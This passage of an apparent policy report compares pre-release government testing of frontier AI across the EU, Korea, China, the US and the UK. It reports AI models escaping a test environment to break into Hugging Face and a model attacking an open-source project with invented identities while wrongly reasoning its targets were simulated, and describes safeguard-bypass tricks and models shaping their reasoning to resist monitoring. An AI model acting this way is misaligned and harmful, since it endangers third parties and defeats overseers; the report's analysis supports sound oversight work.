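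France is different because the EU AI Act applies there. Article 88 of the Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, so the French institute could not regulate them even if the French government wanted it to.

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia dropped an earlier plan for mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and its new institute. The institute's memoranda with developers give it much the same legal footing as Britain's institute. The government proposed a safety regulator in November 2026 that might change this, but had not yet established it.

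### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. It also binds companies based elsewhere if they offer their models in the EU. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have further duties. A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if the model was trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

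Article 55 sets out the further duties. The provider must

- evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

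According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The American executive order is narrower and covers only cyber capabilities.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to review its own model. The AI Office supervises and does not have to test the model itself before launch. Most duties under the Act begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before then.

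The notification rule is an important exception. Under Article 52, a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that a model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power long before a training run, so, according to the Act's preamble, they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The Commission should often hear about a model months before its release, although at that stage it receives only a notice, not the model.

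### The Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail on what counts as an adequate evaluation. To provide more guidance, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

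The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It calls for two main documents. One is a company-wide framework that explains how the company assesses risks, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model gets close to that limit. The company must send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

The other document, a report on each model, describes the model and its safeguards, gives the evaluation results, includes any reports from outside evaluators, and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter interim report without delay.

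The imaginary company with a model due in May planned its training run the previous autumn, so it should have notified the Commission then. The AI Office would know about the model for about half a year before its release. It would get the company's report by launch day, but perhaps not the full version until June. By the time an official disagreed with the company's reasoning, Europeans would usually be using the model already.

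By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Meta's refusal did not free it from Article 55. (The list of more than 180 signatories that the Commission announced in July 2026 belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

### When the EU duties became enforceable

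The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes that year as an adaptation period the Act built in for companies. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

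A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the date for general-purpose models. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028.

高 reports that the Commission also opened three channels for information. Members of the public can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report problems in confidence. Without these channels, the Act would leave the AI Office heavily dependent on what developers write about themselves.

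### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns industry promotion, the labelling of AI output, and "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and lending. Article 32 deals with very large models. A company whose system passes a compute threshold set by government decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the science ministry.

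The Korean approach resembles the European one but is less detailed and puts less pressure on companies. Article 32 does not tie the submission to a launch date, so a company can comply without showing the ministry anything before release. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in the country, which gives officials a local contact that a purely voluntary institute may not have.

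The Act also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, which Britain's institute lacks. But the ministry holds the powers, and the institute provides research and technical advice.

### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator (translation as used in Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Officials read the quoted phrases broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

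In practice, a company waits for the regulator to finish a separate filing process for generative AI before opening its chatbot to the Chinese public. The written requirement sounds milder than licensing, and the older rules on algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, even let a provider file within ten working days after its service starts. For the generative AI filing, the company assesses its own model and sends a report to the regulator's provincial office, which passes it on to the national one. Officials also question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of their questions concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model can complete a lighter registration with the local office.

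A technical standard from February 2024, replaced by a similar national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks that the assessment is meant to address, in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including threats to state power and national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

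The standard also requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions on China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

These tests cover what a model says. They would not show how far it could get into a hospital's network, the kind of risk American and British testers look for. In September 2025 a standards committee under China's internet regulator published a governance framework that discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance, and companies do not have to pass a test based on it before launch.

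The China AI Safety and Development Association is closer to the foreign institutes in its interests. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where researchers study dangerous capabilities. It has no part in the filing system and can't demand access to a model or keep one off the market. The internet regulator can keep a chatbot from opening to the public, but it mostly asks about risks other than dangerous capabilities.

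Carvao sees a similar pattern in the American agreements of May 2026 and China's system, because in both cases the state wants to see powerful models before it is too late for enforcement. Carvao notes that the purposes differ, and warns that an American review without statutory limits, deadlines and rights of appeal could gradually turn into licensing. The two systems are alike mostly in timing, since the American agreements do not let the government block a launch. But the warning is fair, because China's system became stricter in practice than its written rules, and companies had little opportunity to object.

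### "Voluntary" and "mandatory" in practice

The table compares what each system formally requires, as of early December 2026.

| Place | Legal basis | What a developer must do before release | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agreements with the Commerce Department; Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Cyber, biological and chemical |
| United Kingdom | Memoranda and informal agreements | Nothing | Cyber, biological and chemical, criminal misuse, autonomous systems |
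| European Union | AI Act, Articles 52 to 55 | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks; under the code, deliver a report by launch | Cyber, biological and chemical, manipulation, loss of control, fundamental rights |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Manage risks and report to the ministry, with no deadline tied to launch | Safety risks in general |
| China | Interim Measures, Article 17 | Assess the service and complete its filing | Political and social content, discrimination, personal and commercial rights |

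The "nothing" entries in the table are accurate about the law but somewhat misleading about companies. A developer that declines a British request breaks no rule and loses mainly goodwill and some free expert testing. Declining a US request is harder. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan relays. When the White House then asked Anthropic to keep its models from British testers, the company had good reason to think the request might become an order. Both governments were relying on voluntary cooperation, and Anthropic appears to have complied with the US government, which had the power to harm it.

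The European duties had the opposite weakness in their first year. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 reports. The duty to report serious incidents had been law for almost a year, but the Commission could not enforce it until August. The duty also may not cover a model still in testing, given the exclusion in Article 2, and the Commission's new enforcement powers do not resolve that.

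China enforces its rule on generative AI services before launch, but the Interim Measures exclude anyone who develops the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under that wording, a company whose chatbot in China needs a filing can still put the model's weights online for foreign users without one, which is a large gap for anyone worried about hacking.

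## Choosing which models to review

Developers release new models and updates all year, and no government team can test them all. American security agencies therefore score models' hacking skill on a classified test and ask to review the ones that do well. The European Union and South Korea select models by how much computation went into training them. The UK AISI chooses among the models that companies agree to show it, based on the harm it expects each could do. China requires any chatbot offered to its public to go through the filing process, regardless of how powerful the model is.

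An ideal rule would let a company tell months ahead whether its model will need a review, and would require a review of every dangerous model, but none of these rules does both.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training compute is more than 10²⁵ operations. The decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high.

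The usual estimate applies to a dense model, in which every parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two steps. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more.

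Suppose the imaginary company's model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is almost ten times the EU threshold but 4% below the Korean one. With 42 trillion tokens, the model would cross the Korean threshold too.

The formula needs adjusting for two common practices. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. Developers also use reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. If the company's model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, generating each token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so this stage adds about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

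| Imaginary model | Estimated compute | EU line (10²⁵) | Korean line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on 2 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above, if the later stage counts |
| Sparse, 400 billion parameters of which 40 billion work on each token, 40 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

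A model's classification can therefore depend on whether the law counts the later stage of training. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The sparse model is a harder case because it would probably be only somewhat weaker than the dense one, yet it needs a tenth of the compute and stays below both thresholds.

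### What Anthropic disclosed in December

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which disclosed information about training that companies normally keep secret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic.

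Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall below the Korean and Californian thresholds. A commenter under the same post pointed out that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions, and Kaplan's statement doesn't rule that out. An earlier forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, put one model, "probably Mythos 5", at 1.3 × 10²⁷. A threshold of 10²⁶ may still catch the best models while missing the ones just behind them, which are good enough to be worth testing.

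The lower European threshold of 10²⁵ operations has probably remained more effective. A model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations can still be several times over the European threshold, although Anthropic hasn't said where each model falls. A low threshold also covers older models that used as much compute but are much less capable.

Lowering the compute threshold would only help for a while, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a historical rate of efficiency doubling every 16 months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ operations for its reporting rule. At the Reason Foundation's rate, a capability that took that much compute then would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by December 2026.

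Outsiders also can't easily check a model's training compute. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying that Anthropic told him in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that later models would be much bigger. Kilpatrick Townsend cites an Epoch AI forecast of about ten models at or above 10²⁶ by 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people usually overestimate the compute behind Claude models. If he is right, that forecast may have been too high, and regulators who rely on public estimates will get some models wrong, so they need the developer's own records.

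backslashN argues that the figures are bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might soon come from a cluster too small to monitor.

### Why regulators may keep the lines anyway

A company knows its compute budget before training starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A compute threshold is therefore almost the only measure available to a regulator who wants several months' warning. It is also easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute.

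The EU threshold is also flexible. It creates a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and can consider benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold without a new Act. If the sparse model in the table turned out to be very good at attacking networks, the Commission could still designate it, though probably only after someone had discovered that ability.

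California's version is harder to change. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. The law also has a useful second criterion, since its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts a small company that rents a lot of computing power once from those duties, but it would also exempt one that had built something dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the choice of companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape the law for years, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

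Another option is to measure how well the model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies base common limits partly on this measure, called pretraining loss. Kaplan responded with examples where it would be misleading. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The evaluation settings differed between models, so small gaps in the scores mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is not small on this scale. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create other safety problems.

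Anthropic would prefer to combine measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI. For government review, this suggests using compute to select models for a capability test, which would then determine which of those warrant review.

### A classified test

The American order selects models directly by capability. A model that is good enough at hacking becomes a "covered frontier model", however little compute it took to train, so the rule works well for efficient models. Its problems are that the threshold is secret and that it considers only one skill.

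The White House order leaves developers to ask whether their models are covered, but a company that can't see the threshold has trouble knowing whether it should ask. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the White House finished the framework in August, it didn't disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a LessWrong discussion, said that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the researchers who train a model may not know whether the order covers it.

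This makes planning difficult. The imaginary company can work out in the autumn that its model will cross the EU threshold. But it may not learn that the model is covered in the United States until March or April, after it has scheduled the May launch. A large developer that talks to the agencies every week can probably guess whether its model will be covered, but a new developer has less information to guess from.

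A company also can't easily contest a designation, because it can't show that officials misapplied a standard it hasn't read. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It gives no example of this happening, but a secret threshold would make such favouritism hard to prove.

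The tests may have to stay secret, but Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests publishing a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would solve most of the planning problem with little harm to security. Given Anthropic's disclosure, a compute screen would have to be set well below 10²⁶ FLOP to be much use.

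The order's other fault is that it selects models only by their cyber capabilities and ignores biological risks. It is uncertain how often this would matter. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so one that is outstanding at biology will usually be good at programming too, and the cyber test may catch it anyway. The test seems more likely to miss a specialised biology model, or a general model whose developer deliberately weakened its hacking skills. Company staff who attended the August briefing described the criterion as "national security risks", which could include biology, but outsiders can't check this against the text.

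*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would replace the single test with published hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities by hazard level, and biology laboratories have safety levels. Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would write the AI levels within six months. That schedule is optimistic because AI testers still disagree about how much a model's advice would help a real attacker, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a building holds.

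### Choosing by agreement

Britain's approach leaves the most room for judgement. UK AISI staff can ask for a small, efficient model because they have heard it is unusually good at chemistry, or skip a very large one that adds little. They don't need a definition that would hold up in court. The US Commerce Department's agreements work in much the same way.

The testers can choose only among models from developers who cooperate. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap in the American order too, which also relies on companies to volunteer. Careful companies have the least to fear from signing, so those that don't sign may include the ones that most need review. Most of the leading American developers have signed so far, so the concern applies more to newcomers and to companies that fall out with a government.

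It is also hard to decide what counts as a new model. In the 2024 American agreements, companies promised access to their "major new models". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss as 3.5 but scored 10 points higher, so an update with a small change in version number can be a large improvement. If the imaginary company calls its February release a minor update, the testers may never ask for it.

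Under China's rule, officials don't have to estimate a model's capability or wait for a company to volunteer. But they spend time on many harmless chatbots, and a powerful model that isn't open to the Chinese public needs no filing.

### Open-weight and foreign models

No American or British agreement covers a developer in China that publishes its model's weights without first telling either government. The American framework is not meant to cover such releases, and according to Axios it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the open models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

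In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK AISI's estimate is similar. If the American threshold does not change, an open model will probably pass it within a year of the first closed model to do so, and the framework as attendees described it would not cover that open model.

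The exemption also affects competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought that lighter treatment of open models could help Chinese companies, "which is probably not what they want". An American developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, though few would release their main product for free to save 30 days.

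The US government has other ways to deal with Chinese models. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered putting the developers on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered an advisory against using the models. All of these measures would apply after release and mainly affect law-abiding American users, and they would not stop a criminal with a downloaded copy from using it.

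The EU rule, as written, goes further. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some ordinary documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in Europe therefore has the same duties as OpenAI. The Commission might not be able to make a company with few European customers comply, and it could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

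### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months without releasing it. 机器之心 reports that the charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's data also includes an unreleased model from November.

A model can cause harm even if it is only used in-house. Someone could steal its weights, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Companies also increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so a flaw in an internal model could carry over into a product.

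Most selection rules depend on a model being released. The American order lets a company ask about a model under development, but it counts the government's 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, which an internal model may not have. The AI Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that writes the code for next year's chatbot. China's measures apply only to services offered to the public. The British and American testers can examine an internal model if the developer offers it.

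Private evaluators have seen more. The nonprofit METR spent part of October 2026 inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes regular public figures on how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. A government could use such figures to decide when to ask to examine an internal model, though for now each company chooses whether to publish them.

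SB 53 comes closest to a legal duty in this area. It requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the requirement covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so an efficient internal model could fall outside it.

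## Getting access to an unreleased model

The tests a government can run on an unreleased model depend on the kind of access it gets. A login to the finished product is enough to test the safeguards, but not to find out what the model could do without them. American and British testers have had much more than a login because developers agreed to provide it. But the developers' agreement has not always been enough. In September 2026, the White House asked for new models to be held back from the UK AISI.

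### Testing the finished product

The simplest kind of access is an early account. Testers use the same product that customers will use, through a web page or an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model). They can find out whether the safeguards work, and the developer reveals very little.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testing by a private company, Trajectory Labs. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, trying to get it to write attacks on known software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they broke an attack into innocent-looking requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those sessions produced a working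 attack, but only because a weaker model supplied the crucial steps.

This is useful to know about the product, but it doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards. A government needs to know that too, because somebody may later get past the safeguards or steal the weights.

### Removing the safeguards

Safeguards consist of refusals trained into the model and separate filtering programs called classifiers. A developer can switch off the classifiers fairly easily, but to remove the trained refusals, it has to supply a different version of the model, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

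Anthropic ran most of its own hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. In one test, the model turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, with some of the browser's other defences missing. The tasks differed from those of Trajectory Labs, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a tester who saw only Fable 5.1's refusals could not have predicted this success rate.

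Testers can also learn a lot by removing safeguards one at a time. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes testing several versions of an OpenAI model. One had all its safeguards, another had its biological classifiers switched off, and a third had neither classifiers nor trained refusals for biology. SecureBio asked for help with evading screening, the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. The full product refused every time. An early version without classifiers rarely refused, so nearly all the refusals had come from the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on this test even without them. A tester with an ordinary account would have seen only the refusals and had no reason to report a problem.

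The SecureBio case also shows why it matters which version testers get. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and may still be changing the safeguards in the last weeks before launch. Results from an early snapshot can therefore overstate or understate the risks of the released model.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but many developers hide it from customers or show only a summary. Testers who can read the full reasoning have some evidence of why a model did something.

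The UK AISI used such evidence to investigate an accident in its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source software project during one of the institute's hacking evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the situation. In its reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

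The researchers needed to see the model's actions, its reasoning and its answers to direct questions to tell that its justification for the attack was unreliable. Without the reasoning, they would have known that the model attacked but not how it justified doing so. If they had seen only the reasoning, they might have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake about the test.

A model's reasoning may become less informative if the model can control what appears in it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at doing this, and took the finding as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

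### Fine-tuning and the weights

Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller set of examples. A tester might fine-tune the imaginary company's model on records of successful network attacks. If a few hundred examples took the model from mediocre to good at hacking, it probably had most of the skill already and the ordinary test had missed it. Fine-tuning can also help to expose a model that does badly on a test on purpose, and it gives an idea of how much training a thief would need to remove the model's refusals. The developer can offer fine-tuning through an API, so the tester doesn't need the weights.

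Testers who have the weights can do all of this without asking. They can run the model as often as they like, remove the safeguards themselves, and examine the numbers the model computes, which sometimes reveal things that its written answers do not. They can also keep their questions private, whereas a developer can record requests sent to its server and, in principle, train the next model to do well on them.

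Developers have good reason to be reluctant to share a model's weights with government testers, because the weights are the company's most valuable file and each copy is another one to protect. Testers can download the weights of open-weight models, but only once they are public, so governments have their deepest access to models whose release they can no longer influence.

### Testing on classified networks

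Some tests use classified information, so the model has to run inside the government's secure network. A nuclear weapons specialist, for example, can't type a classified question into a company's website to see whether the model can answer it.

Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the model's weights have to be on computers inside the network. The developer, or a cloud company with security clearance, can run those computers and let officials only send queries, without giving them access to the weights. The term "classified testing" describes where a test happens and who may see it, but doesn't specify how much access the testers have to the model.

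### What the American and British testers receive

The American centre frequently gets models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow classified testing. But when NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it did not mention fine-tuning or handing over the weights, and it did not name the models the centre had received.

Anthropic has said that by September 2025 it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). It also gave them early safeguards and data about the classifiers to help them look for ways to bypass them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes two tricks uncovered by the American centre's work with Anthropic: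 claiming that a human had already reviewed something, and substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both vulnerabilities.

Much less is public about the separate review under Executive Order 14409. The order doesn't specify what form the government's access should take. The secure environment and access logs that Axios reported could be used with either a copy of the weights or a version without safeguards on the developer's own servers.

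The UK AISI publishes more of its test results, and companies' system cards fill in some of the rest. In 2026 it had access to at least these models:

- Mythos Preview, including a newer snapshot that the institute reported on in May, about a month after the first one, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, describes;
- Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards disabled;
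- Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic reported the institute's hacking tests in its July system card;
- GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (how well people can detect bad behaviour, for instance from the model's reasoning).

If a system card comes out with the model, a test result in it is good evidence of early access, because the test must have finished by then. The institute's own reports are weaker evidence because it also tests models after release.

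### The EU's right of access

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to access a model, which neither the American nor the British testers have. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

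The source code that runs a language model is fairly short and reveals little about what the model can do, because the abilities are in the weights. The Act doesn't mention weights here, but its reference to other "appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them, as well as a version of the model without safeguards. A provider could well dispute that reading.

The larger limitation is that the Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't count on Article 92 in the weeks before launch. The power became enforceable in August 2026 and is mainly for checking models that Europeans can already use. For an unreleased model, the AI Office has the company's notification and, by launch day, its report.

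European rules indirectly affect access before release. Anthropic brings in outside evaluators under the compliance framework it wrote for the EU code of practice and California's law, and lets them test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This gives private testers access to the model, but the AI Office only reads about it.

### Institutes without documented access

As of early December 2026, the AI institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India, France and Australia have no documented access to unreleased frontier models. One of them may have received a model without announcing it. Australia's memorandums with developers might allow for that, but they are not evidence that it has happened.

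| Body | Who provides access | Documented access before release |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department centre (CAISI until autumn 2026, then CAISSI) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Versions with reduced or no safeguards; agreements allow classified testing |
| US security agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Companies that volunteer | Up to 30 days for covered models; form not public |
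| UK AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | Several snapshots of a model; versions with cyber safeguards off; information about safeguards |
| EU AI Office | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU | Notifications and reports, but no documented access to a model; Article 92 applies mainly after release |
| China's internet regulator | Companies opening a chatbot to the Chinese public | Questions put to the chatbot by officials |
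| Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India, France and Australia | None documented | None documented |

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Access problems affected customers before they affected testers. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails. The government later restored access, but by then people abroad feared losing the best models without warning, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

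After a US government review, Anthropic at first restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. British customers could not use it, but the UK AISI could still test it. During these tests, the model attacked the open-source project. The institute had deliberately given its AI agents internet access, and one of them used invented identities to try to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic said that weak security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

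At the start of September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. It did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. The institute could still query Fable 5.1 after launch, as any customer could, and that model has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but tighter safeguards. The institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 itself and the chance to report findings while Anthropic could still change the product.

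Anthropic did not explain the decision or connect it with the July incident, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The pause in external cyber evaluations may explain it, but pressure from Washington is probably the better explanation, given what came out later that month. When it released the model, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners.

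OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't quite fit an official's later claim that the United States insisted on reviewing every new frontier model first. Astra came out on 3 September, in the same week as Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI rated its cyber capabilities as "critical". The UK AISI did test Astra, and its results were in the system card on launch day. If the official's claim is true, either American agencies had finished with Astra early or nobody had applied the policy to it.

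The Cabinet Office said publicly only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. But Ticong relays that the Financial Times found private concern in Whitehall and at the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some in Britain feared the review of frontier models would become a matter for Washington alone.

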